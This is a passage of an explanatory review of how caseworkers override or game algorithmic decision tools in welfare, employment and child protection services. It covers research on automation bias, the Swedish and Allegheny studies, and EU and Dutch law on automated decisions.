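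Caseworkers can override at different rates even when the average gain is the same. If useful cases have a gain of either 9 or 11 with equal probability, all of them exceed the threshold of 5, and the caseworker uses the override in the first period half of the time. If the gain is either 2 or 18 with equal probability, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but only the 18s exceed it, so the caseworker overrides in the first period only a quarter of the time.

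Pokharel and colleagues prove more generally, for several common families of probability distributions, that multiplying every gain by the same number also multiplies the threshold by that number, so the rate of overrides stays the same. The rate depends instead on the shape of the distribution. If a few cases offer enormous gains, caseworkers do better to wait for them, but if the gains are all similar, they do better to override early and routinely. In one of their simulations of the two-period case, making very large gains more common reduced first-period overrides from about 33 to 28 percent.

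The model suggests that override rates may be low because caseworkers save their objections for the worst cases, even if they think the default is wrong in many others. Low rates therefore don't have to mean that caseworkers agree with the tool or are lazy. But the model assumes that caseworkers know exactly how much an override would help, which is often what is in dispute. It also treats the limit on overrides as a fixed number, while real limits are more flexible.

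The model suits rationed housing better than entitlements. If the client in the invented example qualifies for money for a bed, a caseworker who saves an override for a more serious case next month is refusing money the office owes the client. The model can explain why a caseworker under pressure might do this, but it doesn't justify the refusal.

### Homelessness placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in an emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They used their own judgement rather than a scoring tool, so they had no recommendation to override. The researchers instead trained a small decision tree on 34 household characteristics to predict the usual placement, and counted any placement that differed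 from the prediction as an override.

Caseworkers' overrides shifted towards whichever kind of place had recently become free. The table shows how the odds of each kind of override changed when the number of households leaving a service in the previous week was one standard deviation higher.

| More households leaving in the previous week | Shelter, although the tree predicted transitional housing | Transitional housing, although the tree predicted a shelter |
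|---|---|---|
| Shelters (5.7 more) | 16% higher | 16% lower |
| Transitional housing (4.4 more) | 19% lower | 10% higher (weak evidence) |

The odds of an override also varied with the day and month. They were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41 percent lower in December than in October, when the federal fiscal year begins. This pattern looks like the early, routine use of overrides that the model recommends when gains are similar.

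Pokharel and colleagues caution that these results are descriptive. Fewer staff work at weekends, and households that wait until Monday may be in worse shape than those who come on other days. A larger share of unusual cases would raise the override rate even if caseworkers weren't rationing their discretion. The link with free places could also have a simpler explanation, that caseworkers use their discretion differently when places are scarce. Since the decision tree only approximates what caseworkers usually did, some of the "overrides" may have been ordinary practice that the tree didn't capture.

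The St. Louis data therefore support the model only weakly, and they don't show how people treat a computer's advice. But they suggest that a departure from the usual decision can depend on something unrelated to the client, such as how many people moved out of a hostel last week.

### Changing the answers

A caseworker who changes the inputs may not need to override the result. In Poland, counsellors had to record what made it difficult for a person to take up work, choosing from 22 answers in the software. The list did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although people often mentioned them. Some counsellors picked the nearest answer. One chose "too much competition" for a person whose only problem was the lack of an address. Another asked whether the homeless person also had a listed problem, such as poor health.

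A third response was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated. The counsellor may have thought this realistic, but it cut the person off from most programmes. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the list of answers from clients, so clients couldn't object to the answer the counsellor had chosen.

Counsellors had to interpret many answers, even ones that were on the list. Someone might agree to a three-hour daily commute, but only for a good wage, and the counsellor had to decide whether this counted as willingness to commute. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that counsellors sometimes skipped questions whose answers they thought they knew. The 0.58 percent override rate does not include these judgements because counsellors made them before the software produced a profile.

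In Wisconsin, child welfare staff changed scores more deliberately. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, studied a non-profit agency that works for the state and must use an algorithm called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). Over two years, one of the researchers observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. Caseworkers score a foster child on 104 items. The algorithm then recommends mental health services and a level of foster home, and calculates how much the state pays the foster parents.

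CANS covers the child's behaviour over the past 30 days, but staff may know that a child will soon need more care. One child became severely ill every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after the child full-time. Staff raised the scores in advance because the tool had no way to take this knowledge into account.

Caseworkers also raised scores to increase foster parents' payments. The basic payment was low and good foster homes were rare, so a higher payment could keep a child from moving again. The score also fell when a child's behaviour improved, so foster parents who did well earned less. But some foster parents demanded the payment they had received for a previous child, and caseworkers felt pressure to produce a matching score.

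In other cases, staff changed the scores to match the available places. If CANS recommended a residential centre but every centre was full, they rescored the child for a group home or foster home, even if that home was poorly equipped for the child's needs.

Saxena and Guha call all this repair work, meaning extra labour that gets a process working again after the tool has disrupted it. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to do it without attracting attention. "Repair" fairly describes what the caseworker who planned for a predictable crisis did, but it is too generous a term for some of the other changes. The scores stopped describing the children's real needs, and some children were sent to services they didn't need. Any model later trained on these scores would reflect what staff had to enter to get a payment or a place. An auditor who compared recommendations with placements would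 find that they agreed, because staff had changed the scores until the recommendation fitted.

The problem was partly how the agency used the score. CANS was originally a structured way for professionals to discuss a child. A therapist at the agency did not object to that use, but did object when people entered the data into a computer and made decisions according to whether the numbers had improved. An earlier study of the same child welfare system, *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), had concluded that relying too heavily on algorithms for administrative purposes can damage caseworkers' discretion.

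Danish job centre staff sometimes change a client's official status. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, describe a woman who had misused cannabis for years. She was classed as ready for work, and neither her cannabis use nor treatment for it exempted her from the weekly job applications. Her caseworker registered her as on sick leave until their next meeting so that she could start treatment. The caseworker expected that she would otherwise either not get to rehab or miss appointments at the job centre, and missed appointments would force the caseworker to sanction her.

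This caseworker was working around a rule, not an algorithm's advice, and did so by following the sick-leave rules on paper while stretching the reason for the leave. The choice still resembles that of Lene's caseworker, who left the official status alone and quietly asked for fewer applications than the law required. Software that checked both files would find a breach only in Lene's.

### Rotterdam's dashboard

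Staff can also respond to a tool they doubt or dislike by giving it as little data as possible. Kersing studied this in Rotterdam's welfare department, where a dashboard introduced in 2021 gave work coaches an overview of their clients and helped match those clients with job vacancies. The dashboard didn't recommend refusing benefits, so the study doesn't show what staff do when software recommends refusing a client they believe.

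Kersing interviewed 34 coaches, quality officers and managers and observed seven meetings in the autumn of 2021. Coaches who enjoyed planning and keeping track of numbers liked the dashboard. Others saw personal contact as the core of their job and thought the dashboard took time away from it. A typical coach had about 120 clients, although staff considered 80 manageable. Coaches reported spending 70 to 80 percent of their time on administration related to the dashboard.

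Sceptical coaches postponed entering data, entered the bare minimum or entered nothing. Some kept unofficial "shadow lists" of their clients and went on working as before. Outright refusal was rare. Falling behind with the paperwork was safer than objecting openly, because coaches could plausibly blame their workload.

Managers sent round a weekly list of missing data, and coaches didn't want to appear on it. One coach spent the first meeting with each new client filling in the required fields and waited until the second to get to know them. Even an enthusiastic user who taught colleagues to use the dashboard admitted to completing records just to avoid a manager's questions. Pressure to enter data can thus produce full records that reflect little knowledge of the client. A manager gave the example of a field showing that coach and client had discussed education. The field doesn't show what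 the client said or whether they felt heard.

Three specialised teams worked with asylum seekers, former prisoners and people with several serious problems. They needed different information, but the city changed the dashboard only if the change was useful to all teams. The dashboard's manager eventually excluded two of the specialised teams from the project. Their coaches no longer had to use a tool that didn't suit them, but the project lost the people who could best explain what the data left out.

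Most staff did recognise one advantage of the dashboard. Coaches could see which clients they hadn't met for more than three months, so quiet clients were less likely to be forgotten. The study covers only the first months of the project, during the pandemic, and resistance may since have faded with practice or hardened.

### Looking for support

Some caseworkers object openly, even when they need permission. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American hotline for reports of child maltreatment where a supervisor had to approve certain overrides. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was a wrong estimate of the risk. Requiring a supervisor's approval therefore doesn't necessarily suppress overrides, at least where staff expect a fair hearing. In Poland, by contrast, staff rarely made changes even though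 nobody had to approve them in advance.

Staff who don't understand a tool may also investigate it together. Saxena and Guha cite research on child protection workers in Allegheny County who received very little information about how their screening tool worked. The workers found it unreliable and made a game of learning more about its behaviour.

Flügge and colleagues found that caseworkers may want an algorithm's advice to help them persuade other people. In a workshop, they asked about 35 Danish caseworkers to vote on an imagined tool. On whether to request a client's medical records, 14 wanted the tool to advise, 9 were willing to let it decide, and no one rejected it. The caseworkers thought a recommendation from software would help them convince a manager to pay for medical reports and convince clients to accept an internship.

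Caseworkers were more cautious about harder decisions. Seven of 21 wanted no algorithm for deciding whether to move a client to a less demanding internship for health reasons. Interviews about real cases also showed that asking for medical records can be difficult, because a client may take the request as a sign of distrust. The votes reflect caseworkers' hopes for a tool that didn't exist, so they are poor evidence of how staff would use a real one.

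Still, caseworkers may plausibly want to use the tool's advice to support their own arguments. This could help a client whose caseworker is already on their side. But a client whose caseworker doubts them would have both the caseworker's judgment and the tool's recommendation against them, even if the tool had used the same incomplete file that made the caseworker doubtful.

### Following the tool to avoid blame

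Caseworkers can blame the computer if they follow a wrong recommendation, but have only their own judgement to point to if they override a correct one. *Computer Says No* (2021), which examines responsibility in organisations that use such tools, attributes automation bias partly to people finding it easier to assign responsibility for a decision to an automated system.

The same work reports that people who feel accountable for their decisions examine them more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. This seems to contradict the Polish experience, where fear of having to answer for a decision discouraged overrides. The reason may be that Polish counsellors had to justify a changed profile but not an unchanged one. The Dutch municipality that uses Avola likewise checks departures from the tool's advice. Caseworkers who also expected questions about wrongly accepted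 recommendations would have a reason to look at the evidence in every case.

But complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on decision aids, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. A Polish counsellor with 20 seconds per question had little time to find a reason to disagree with the tool, let alone write it down.

### Experiments on automation bias and stereotypes

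It is hard to tell from office statistics whether a caseworker deferred to a tool or agreed with it. Experiments make this easier because the researchers control the advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made fictional decisions about teachers' contracts. They received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with information that gave them a reason to doubt it.

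In the first experiment, with 605 participants, and the second, with 904, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert. The researchers therefore found no automation bias, but they tested only for extra deference to a machine. People could follow a lot of bad advice from the algorithm without showing this bias, as long as they followed a human expert's bad advice just as often. It makes little difference to a wrongly refused client whether the caseworker would have trusted a human adviser equally.

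The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about a group. Participants did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found that participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to a person, but it did not replicate the selective adherence.

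Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no comparable group of civil servants who hadn't heard of the scandal. Civil servants may differ from other people in this way even without a scandal, or the earlier result may have been due to chance.

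*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites numerous studies in which people, including experts, deferred to automated systems and examined the evidence less carefully. It also cites experiments in which people showed racial bias in how they used an algorithm's advice, so the failed replication among Dutch civil servants is not a good reason to dismiss selective adherence.

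A later experiment in a military setting, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. It counted following any wrong advice as automation bias, whether or not the participant trusted a machine more than a person. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of trials and cadets in 3.9 percent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

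These results suggest that blind obedience is less common than the Polish override rate might imply. The greater danger may be that caseworkers trust the tool selectively, when it fits what they already believe. A caseworker who believes that clients who say they have separated often hide a partner could accept the refusal in the invented example without looking at the ex-partner's lease, but question a recommendation to pay. It is still uncertain whether municipal caseworkers behave like this, because the participants in these experiments had no client in front of them and no supervisor who would later ask why they didn't follow the advice.

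## Does the caseworker's judgement improve the decision?

A caseworker who overrides a tool may correct a mistake or introduce one. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If caseworkers override 40 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones, 105 of the final decisions are wrong, five more than if the office had simply followed the tool. These caseworkers were eight times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and that still wasn't enough. If a share *e* of the recommendations is wrong, overrides reduce the number of errors only when

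share of wrong recommendations overridden ÷ share of right ones overridden > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

If 10 percent of a tool's recommendations are wrong, caseworkers make its decisions more accurate only if they override wrong recommendations at more than 9 times the rate at which they override correct ones. The threshold falls to about 2.3 times if 30 percent are wrong. Caseworkers can therefore improve on a poor tool fairly easily, but they have to be very selective about overriding a good one.

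### What counts as better

The calculation counts all errors equally, but a welfare office may not want to. A wrongful refusal can leave a person without money for food, while a wrongful payment costs the municipality money it can often recover. An office that cares mainly about wrongful refusals might be pleased with caseworkers who prevent 40 of them but make 45 wrongful payments.

When help is rationed, the office also has to choose whether to prioritize the people in greatest need or those who would benefit most, as in Allegheny County's housing queue. It may also want to treat groups more equally, and a decision that is better by one of these standards can be worse by another.

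Accurate predictions don't guarantee good decisions or outcomes. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, argue that researchers should judge a tool by the decisions and outcomes that follow from it. One of their examples is a system in Wisconsin that predicts which pupils will drop out of school. A study suggested that the system had done little or nothing to help pupils succeed.

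Direct comparisons between caseworkers and tools in municipal income support are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from employment services, child protection and criminal courts, and from experiments.

### Need and effect in the Swedish employment service

The most detailed comparison comes from Sweden's national employment service. Its caseworkers decide whether a newly unemployed person should look for a job alone or join a programme, which can mean coaching, training or a language course. An algorithm uses 26 pieces of data to estimate the person's chance of finding work within six months without a programme. If the estimate is below a cut-off, which depends on how long the person has been unemployed, the algorithm recommends a programme. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the estimate, talks to the jobseeker and then decides.

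Rambjer sets out why a caseworker might improve on such a recommendation even if the prediction is perfect. The value of giving someone a place is

α × (1 − *y*₀) + (1 − α) × γ

Here *y*₀ is the person's chance of finding work alone, γ is the amount by which the programme would raise that chance, and α is the weight the government gives to need. Suppose Anna has a 20 percent chance alone and 25 percent with a programme, while Björn has 50 percent alone and 70 percent with a programme. Anna's need is greater, but Björn would gain four times as much. Anna should get the place if α is above one-third, and Björn should if it is below. The algorithm estimates only *y*₀, so it always puts Anna first. A caseworker who can tell that the programme suits Björn could do better.

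Rambjer analysed 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022 to find out whether caseworkers do this. Jobseekers booked a time for a remote meeting without knowing whom they would meet, so each caseworker saw a practically random selection of them. If one caseworker's jobseekers did better than another's, the caseworker's decisions are a likely reason.

Rambjer measured how well decisions followed need by looking at the people left to search for work alone. If a caseworker and the algorithm each leave 87 people in 100 to search alone, whichever better recognises who will cope should have more of those 87 in work six months later. However, nobody can observe how people sent to a programme would have done without it.

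Rambjer's solution was to use the differences between caseworkers, who left between 71 and 97 percent of their jobseekers to search alone. To test the algorithm at a given cut-off, Rambjer looked only at jobseekers who scored above it. Their employment rates differed somewhat between caseworkers who left more people to search alone and those who left fewer. Rambjer drew a line through these rates and extended it to an imaginary caseworker who leaves everyone to search alone, which gave an estimated employment rate for the whole group. This estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. When Rambjer replaced that assumption with best-case and worst-case ones, the resulting range was too wide to be of much use.

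### What the Swedish caseworkers achieved

Caseworkers departed from the recommendation in about 13.5 percent of cases. They sent 12.6 percent of people to programmes, while the algorithm would have sent 9 percent. Among those left to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people. Only one caseworker in five did better than the algorithm.

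The caseworkers are 0.5 points below a random allocation in the paper's text, but 0.5 points above it in the table. The table is probably right, because it also shows the algorithm 1.8 points above random, and subtracting the 1.3-point gap between the algorithm and the caseworkers leaves 0.5.

Total employment seems to have fallen when caseworkers departed from the algorithm. It should have risen if they were giving up some need for greater benefit, as in Björn's case. Compared with a caseworker who always followed the algorithm, one who departed from it at the average rate had 1.4 percentage points fewer jobseekers in full-time work after six months. After 12 months the estimated loss was about half as large and no longer statistically significant. Programmes can delay a job search and help people find work later, but most of the six-month loss came from which people the caseworkers chose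 rather than how many they sent.

This second comparison is less reliable than the random meetings make it seem. People met caseworkers at random, but how often a caseworker departed from the algorithm was not random, and those who did so often may also have been worse at choosing a programme. Rambjer checked one measure of that skill and found no significant link with how often caseworkers departed from the algorithm. Even with this limitation, the study gives little support to the idea that these caseworkers knew who would benefit most.

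The algorithm that caseworkers failed to beat classified only 68 percent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 percent for random classification, and it relied heavily on data about the jobseeker's postcode area. In April 2023 the service replaced it with a more accurate version and let caseworkers override the result without the committee approval that some changes had previously required, so caseworkers and the algorithm may compare differently now.

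### Which reasons held up

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they let someone search alone although the algorithm had recommended job search assistance. The table shows the share of these people who found full-time work within six months, alongside the estimated average of about 56 percent for all jobseekers searching alone.

| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
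| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| High chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Gets help from an organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

Caseworkers did best when they had learned a definite fact, such as a job offer. Their general impression that someone would cope was also better than chance. Rambjer therefore doubts that poor prediction explains the whole result and suspects that caseworkers were pursuing other aims.

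Some caseworkers who departed from the algorithm may have been applying the rules. People who sit on a company's board or already get help elsewhere are not eligible for these programmes, so a caseworker who followed the algorithm in such a case would have broken the service's criteria. These cases make caseworkers look worse in the comparison, although they had no real choice.

The people who declined a programme are the closest parallel to a client whose stated need conflicts with a recommendation. Most of them did not find work within six months, so declining did not reliably indicate that they would manage alone. They may still have been right that the programme would not help, because nobody observed how they would have done in it.

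### Immigrants and people born in Sweden

The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of natives. Immigrants had a lower chance of finding work, but Rambjer calculates that this explained only a small part of the gap. Caseworkers closed most of the gap, mainly by sending more natives to programmes. After their decisions, the shares were 15.3 percent for immigrants and 12.7 percent for natives.

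By the standard of equal access, this was an improvement. But natives whose caseworkers departed from the algorithm more often were less likely to be in work after six months, and there was no clear change for immigrants. Caseworkers also created a new gap between men and women. They sent 14.3 percent of men to programmes and 12.3 percent of women, although the algorithm had recommended programmes slightly more often for women.

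Natives gained from equal access only if the programme was a benefit rather than a burden. A jobseeker who wants training may welcome it, but one who refuses it can face a sanction.

### Child protection staff who saw the wrong score

An older study, of Allegheny County's child maltreatment hotline, is more encouraging about human judgement. Since August 2016, the hotline's staff have seen a score from 1 to 20 when they decide which reports to investigate. They need a supervisor's approval to turn down the cases with the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home. Some time after the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had replaced some of the data with zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores.

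*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* used this accident to test whether staff would follow the incorrect scores. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. This suggests that staff had picked out families who needed attention.

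Staff were worse at rejecting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases that the screen marked as mandatory, and 57 percent of those it marked only because of the fault. In a welfare office, the comparable error would be investigating an honest client whom the tool had flagged.

The study is also limited because its "correct" score is the one the tool would have shown without the fault, and that score can be wrong about a family too. Staff compensated for missing data, which is easier than predicting better than a tool that works properly.

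They also had unusually good conditions for spotting errors. They had heard the call and could open the original records, where the missing data were still visible. They had learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would spot errors as well.

### Smaller racial gaps, but compared with what?

Other researchers used records from the same hotline for 2016 to 2018 to study how human judgement affected Black and white children. After they first published their results in early 2022, the county told them the data were unsuitable. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with new data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

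| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main result held after the correction. The racial gap in investigation rates was much smaller when staff used the tool than it would have been if the tool had decided alone. The ratio between the two rates was also lower, at 1.16 instead of 1.36, so the gap did not shrink just because staff investigated fewer children. But the gap was almost the same before the county introduced the tool, which means that staff prevented the tool from widening it but did little to narrow it.

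A smaller gap also doesn't show that staff investigated the right children. In the first analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Staff also weren't trying to predict the outcomes the tool was built to predict, so measuring how accurately they did so is not a fair test of their work.

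### A randomised trial in Colorado

Both Allegheny studies analyse past decisions. A later trial in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?*, randomly assigned families to two groups. Child protection teams could see a score estimating a child's risk of being removed from home within two years for one group, and worked as before for the other. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children.

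Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries. On an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, they did 0.05 standard deviations better. That result was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), but the hospital data are a strength of the study because neither the tool nor the teams produced them.

The teams did not investigate more families, or simply investigate those with high scores. The score summarised a family's history and included nothing from the new report, which the team had just heard read aloud. The researchers think the score saved the teams some of the work of looking up old records and left them more time to consider what had changed. Most of the improvement was in the more complex cases.

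The trial shows that the tool helped the staff. It gives weaker evidence that the staff improved on the tool's decisions, because the county could not legally or practically let the tool decide alone. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if it had, and by their estimates staff with the tool did better than the tool would have by itself. They also found that teams with the tool's score investigated fewer low-risk Black children, but Black children made up only about 4 percent of the sample.

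### Overseers who know no more than the tool

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The experiment concerned hiring and lending, not welfare. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

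About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told participants what their AI did, including that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

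But even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. So people can ignore much of a tool's good advice and still absorb its bias.

The experiment gave human judgement little chance to help. The researchers deliberately gave the AI only the facts about applicants that participants saw, such as age, education and an interview score. Participants could not telephone an applicant or ask for a document. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their value lay in assessing a person's particular situation, which the experiment did not let them do. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not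 enough and that organisations should monitor the outcomes of decisions made with AI.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green argues more generally in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, because they are bad at telling when a recommendation is wrong. Governments often accept that a tool may be wrong or biased, but defend using it by saying that a person makes the final decision. According to Green, this safeguard makes a flawed tool look acceptable without correcting it, and lets the agency and the vendor blame the person who made the decision. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool.

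The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports the claim that people are poor overseers. So do the Swedish results, although caseworkers there seem to have failed differently, by making moderately useful advice worse. The Allegheny staff are the best counterexample. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff need enough autonomy to contradict a tool because any tool will sometimes fail, which is nearly the opposite of Green's conclusion. The Colorado trial also counts against the view that people can't use a tool well.

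Evidence from criminal courts partly supports both sides. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on judges who receive risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. It finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and in one American programme the scores' influence fell over time. But in the first randomised field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges who saw the scores made about as many errors as judges who didn't. Those who saw them followed the recommendations about 70 percent of the time, so they were using their discretion, but this did not lead to detectably better decisions.

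Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because an experiment can't show why a council bought a tool. The Dutch municipality that uses Avola fits the argument, though, because it points to its caseworkers' final say but doesn't count errors. Saxena and Guha notice something similar in Allegheny County, where hotline staff had to reduce the tool's bias. Their success makes the arrangement less harmful, but correcting the tool became part of their job.

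Oversight also needs a standard for judging whether a decision is correct. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that for some tasks the unbiased correct outcome is unclear or changes over time, which makes it hard to prove that a tool has unduly influenced a person. For example, a municipality can't look up the right number of hours of home care the way it can check who lives at an address.

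Green is right that the agency should have to show that its oversight works, because oversight often fails. But the stronger claim, that people cannot oversee the tool effectively, doesn't fit the evidence from Allegheny and Colorado, where staff had information that the tool lacked.

### When a caseworker should add something

In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, a tool predicts from recorded data, *X*. A person can also use relevant facts that nobody recorded, *U*, but noise, ε, such as tiredness or someone's manner, can also affect their judgement. Human judgement improves the prediction if the person gains more accuracy from *U* than they lose through ε and through treating similar cases inconsistently.

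Research on 62 American judges, which the review describes, suggests that having more information than the algorithm helps when judges can tell which parts of it matter. Some judges did better than the algorithm, and they seemed to pay attention to aggravating circumstances that it did not consider. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this was not a particularly good sign of future misconduct.

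A caseworker should therefore be most useful when the client can supply a relevant fact that the records lack and the error is one a person can see. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish tasks where a person could in principle know the truth now from predictions about someone's future, where people tend to do worse than statistical models. For example, a caseworker could find out whether an ex-partner has moved out, but could only predict whether a client will find work within six months. The caseworker also needs time to open the file, ask a question and read the answer, which the hotline staff in Allegheny had and the Polish counsellors mostly did not.

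A caseworker who looks at the same fields as the tool, with no time to contact the client, adds little except inconsistency. Caseworkers who never learn how their decisions turned out also can't know which of their impressions to trust, and participants in the Joint Research Centre's study complained about this lack of feedback. A biased caseworker's override can bring back a disparity that the tool would have avoided, and Amsterdam's caseworkers had biases of their own when they screened applications by hand.

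In the invented example, a lease or a home visit gives the caseworker a good reason to override the refusal. In a housing queue, a feeling that this client will cope better than the next one is a much weaker reason. A specific fact that the score left out, such as a violent partner who has found the client's address, would be a stronger reason than that feeling.

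## What does the law require, and can a client challenge a refusal?

In the invented example, the ex-partner's lease helps the client only if they can show it to someone who can change the decision. Administrative law is supposed to guarantee that chance, and did so long before welfare offices used algorithmic tools.

### What the office owes the client before it refuses

An office that is about to refuse help usually has to look into the facts, hear the client, give reasons and allow an appeal. How far each duty goes depends on the country.

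The Dutch General Administrative Law Act requires an authority to gather the necessary facts before it decides. If the authority wants to refuse an application because of facts about the applicant that differ from what the applicant supplied, it must first let the applicant respond. For example, if a client wrote on the form that their partner had left but the register still lists the partner, the office would have to ask about it before refusing.

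However, the act has long let authorities skip this step when the decision is about money, the client can object afterwards, and a successful objection can fully undo the harm. A municipality could argue that paying later undoes the harm of a refusal. That argument is more convincing for a television than for a bed, because a later payment does not undo three months of sleeping on the floor.

The office must also give sound reasons for its decision. A client who disagrees normally has six weeks to object to the municipality, which then reconsiders the whole case and usually has to offer a hearing. After that the client can go to the district court and finally to the Centrale Raad van Beroep. An objection doesn't suspend the decision, so a client who can't wait has to ask a judge for a provisional ruling, like the one in the Rotterdam bathrobe case.

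German social law explicitly covers automated decisions. Municipalities and counties run much of the country's last-resort social assistance, and the code of procedure requires them to investigate the facts on their own initiative. If they issue decisions automatically, they must consider facts supplied by the client that matter to the individual case and that the automatic procedure would not find. A client left without a bed or a fridge could rely on this rule, since no register records who took the furniture.

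Under Article 17 of the Dutch Participation Act, clients also have a duty to report any facts that they can reasonably see might affect their benefit, whether or not the office asks. Kersing points out that the word "reasonably" gives officials a lot of discretion, and that the duty conflicts with the principle in data protection law that an office should collect only the data it needs. Because of this duty, a client who never mentioned the separation would be in a much weaker position than one who reported it and was not believed.

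### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. A welfare office would normally need such a law, which must contain suitable safeguards.

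The word "solely" seems to exclude most municipal tools, because a caseworker signs the decision. The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, made that argument harder to make in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who could not get a loan asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough description of its method but withheld the weights. It also argued that its business partners made the decisions.

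The court disagreed. It relied on the German court's finding that when a consumer applied for a bank loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It held that calculating a score that plays such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. The German court had worried that otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since SCHUFA had not made the decision and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Welfare clients could also be left without an explanation if their municipality buys a tool from a vendor that keeps its method secret.

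SCHUFA passed its score to another company, so national courts still have to work out how far the ruling applies to an office that runs its own tool. Override rates would be relevant evidence of whether the tool effectively made the decision. Polish counsellors almost never changed the computer's profile, which closely resembles the banks' behaviour. Swedish employment caseworkers departed from their algorithm more often, so their case is harder to classify. A low override rate alone can't prove that the tool decided, because caseworkers may have examined each case and agreed with the tool. But an office that relies on this explanation should be able to show that its caseworkers examined the cases.

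In a more recent case, a European data protection authority fined an online platform that had automatically deactivated accounts, without any review, over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The investigation began with complaints from 171 people, and the company can still appeal. Commenting on the case, the National Law Review argues that routinely approving a system's recommendations is unlikely to satisfy Article 22 either. The reviewer needs enough information and authority to depart from a recommendation.

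The European Commission proposed moving Article 22 away from its current form, a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among the member states in spring 2026 left this change out.

### What an explanation must contain

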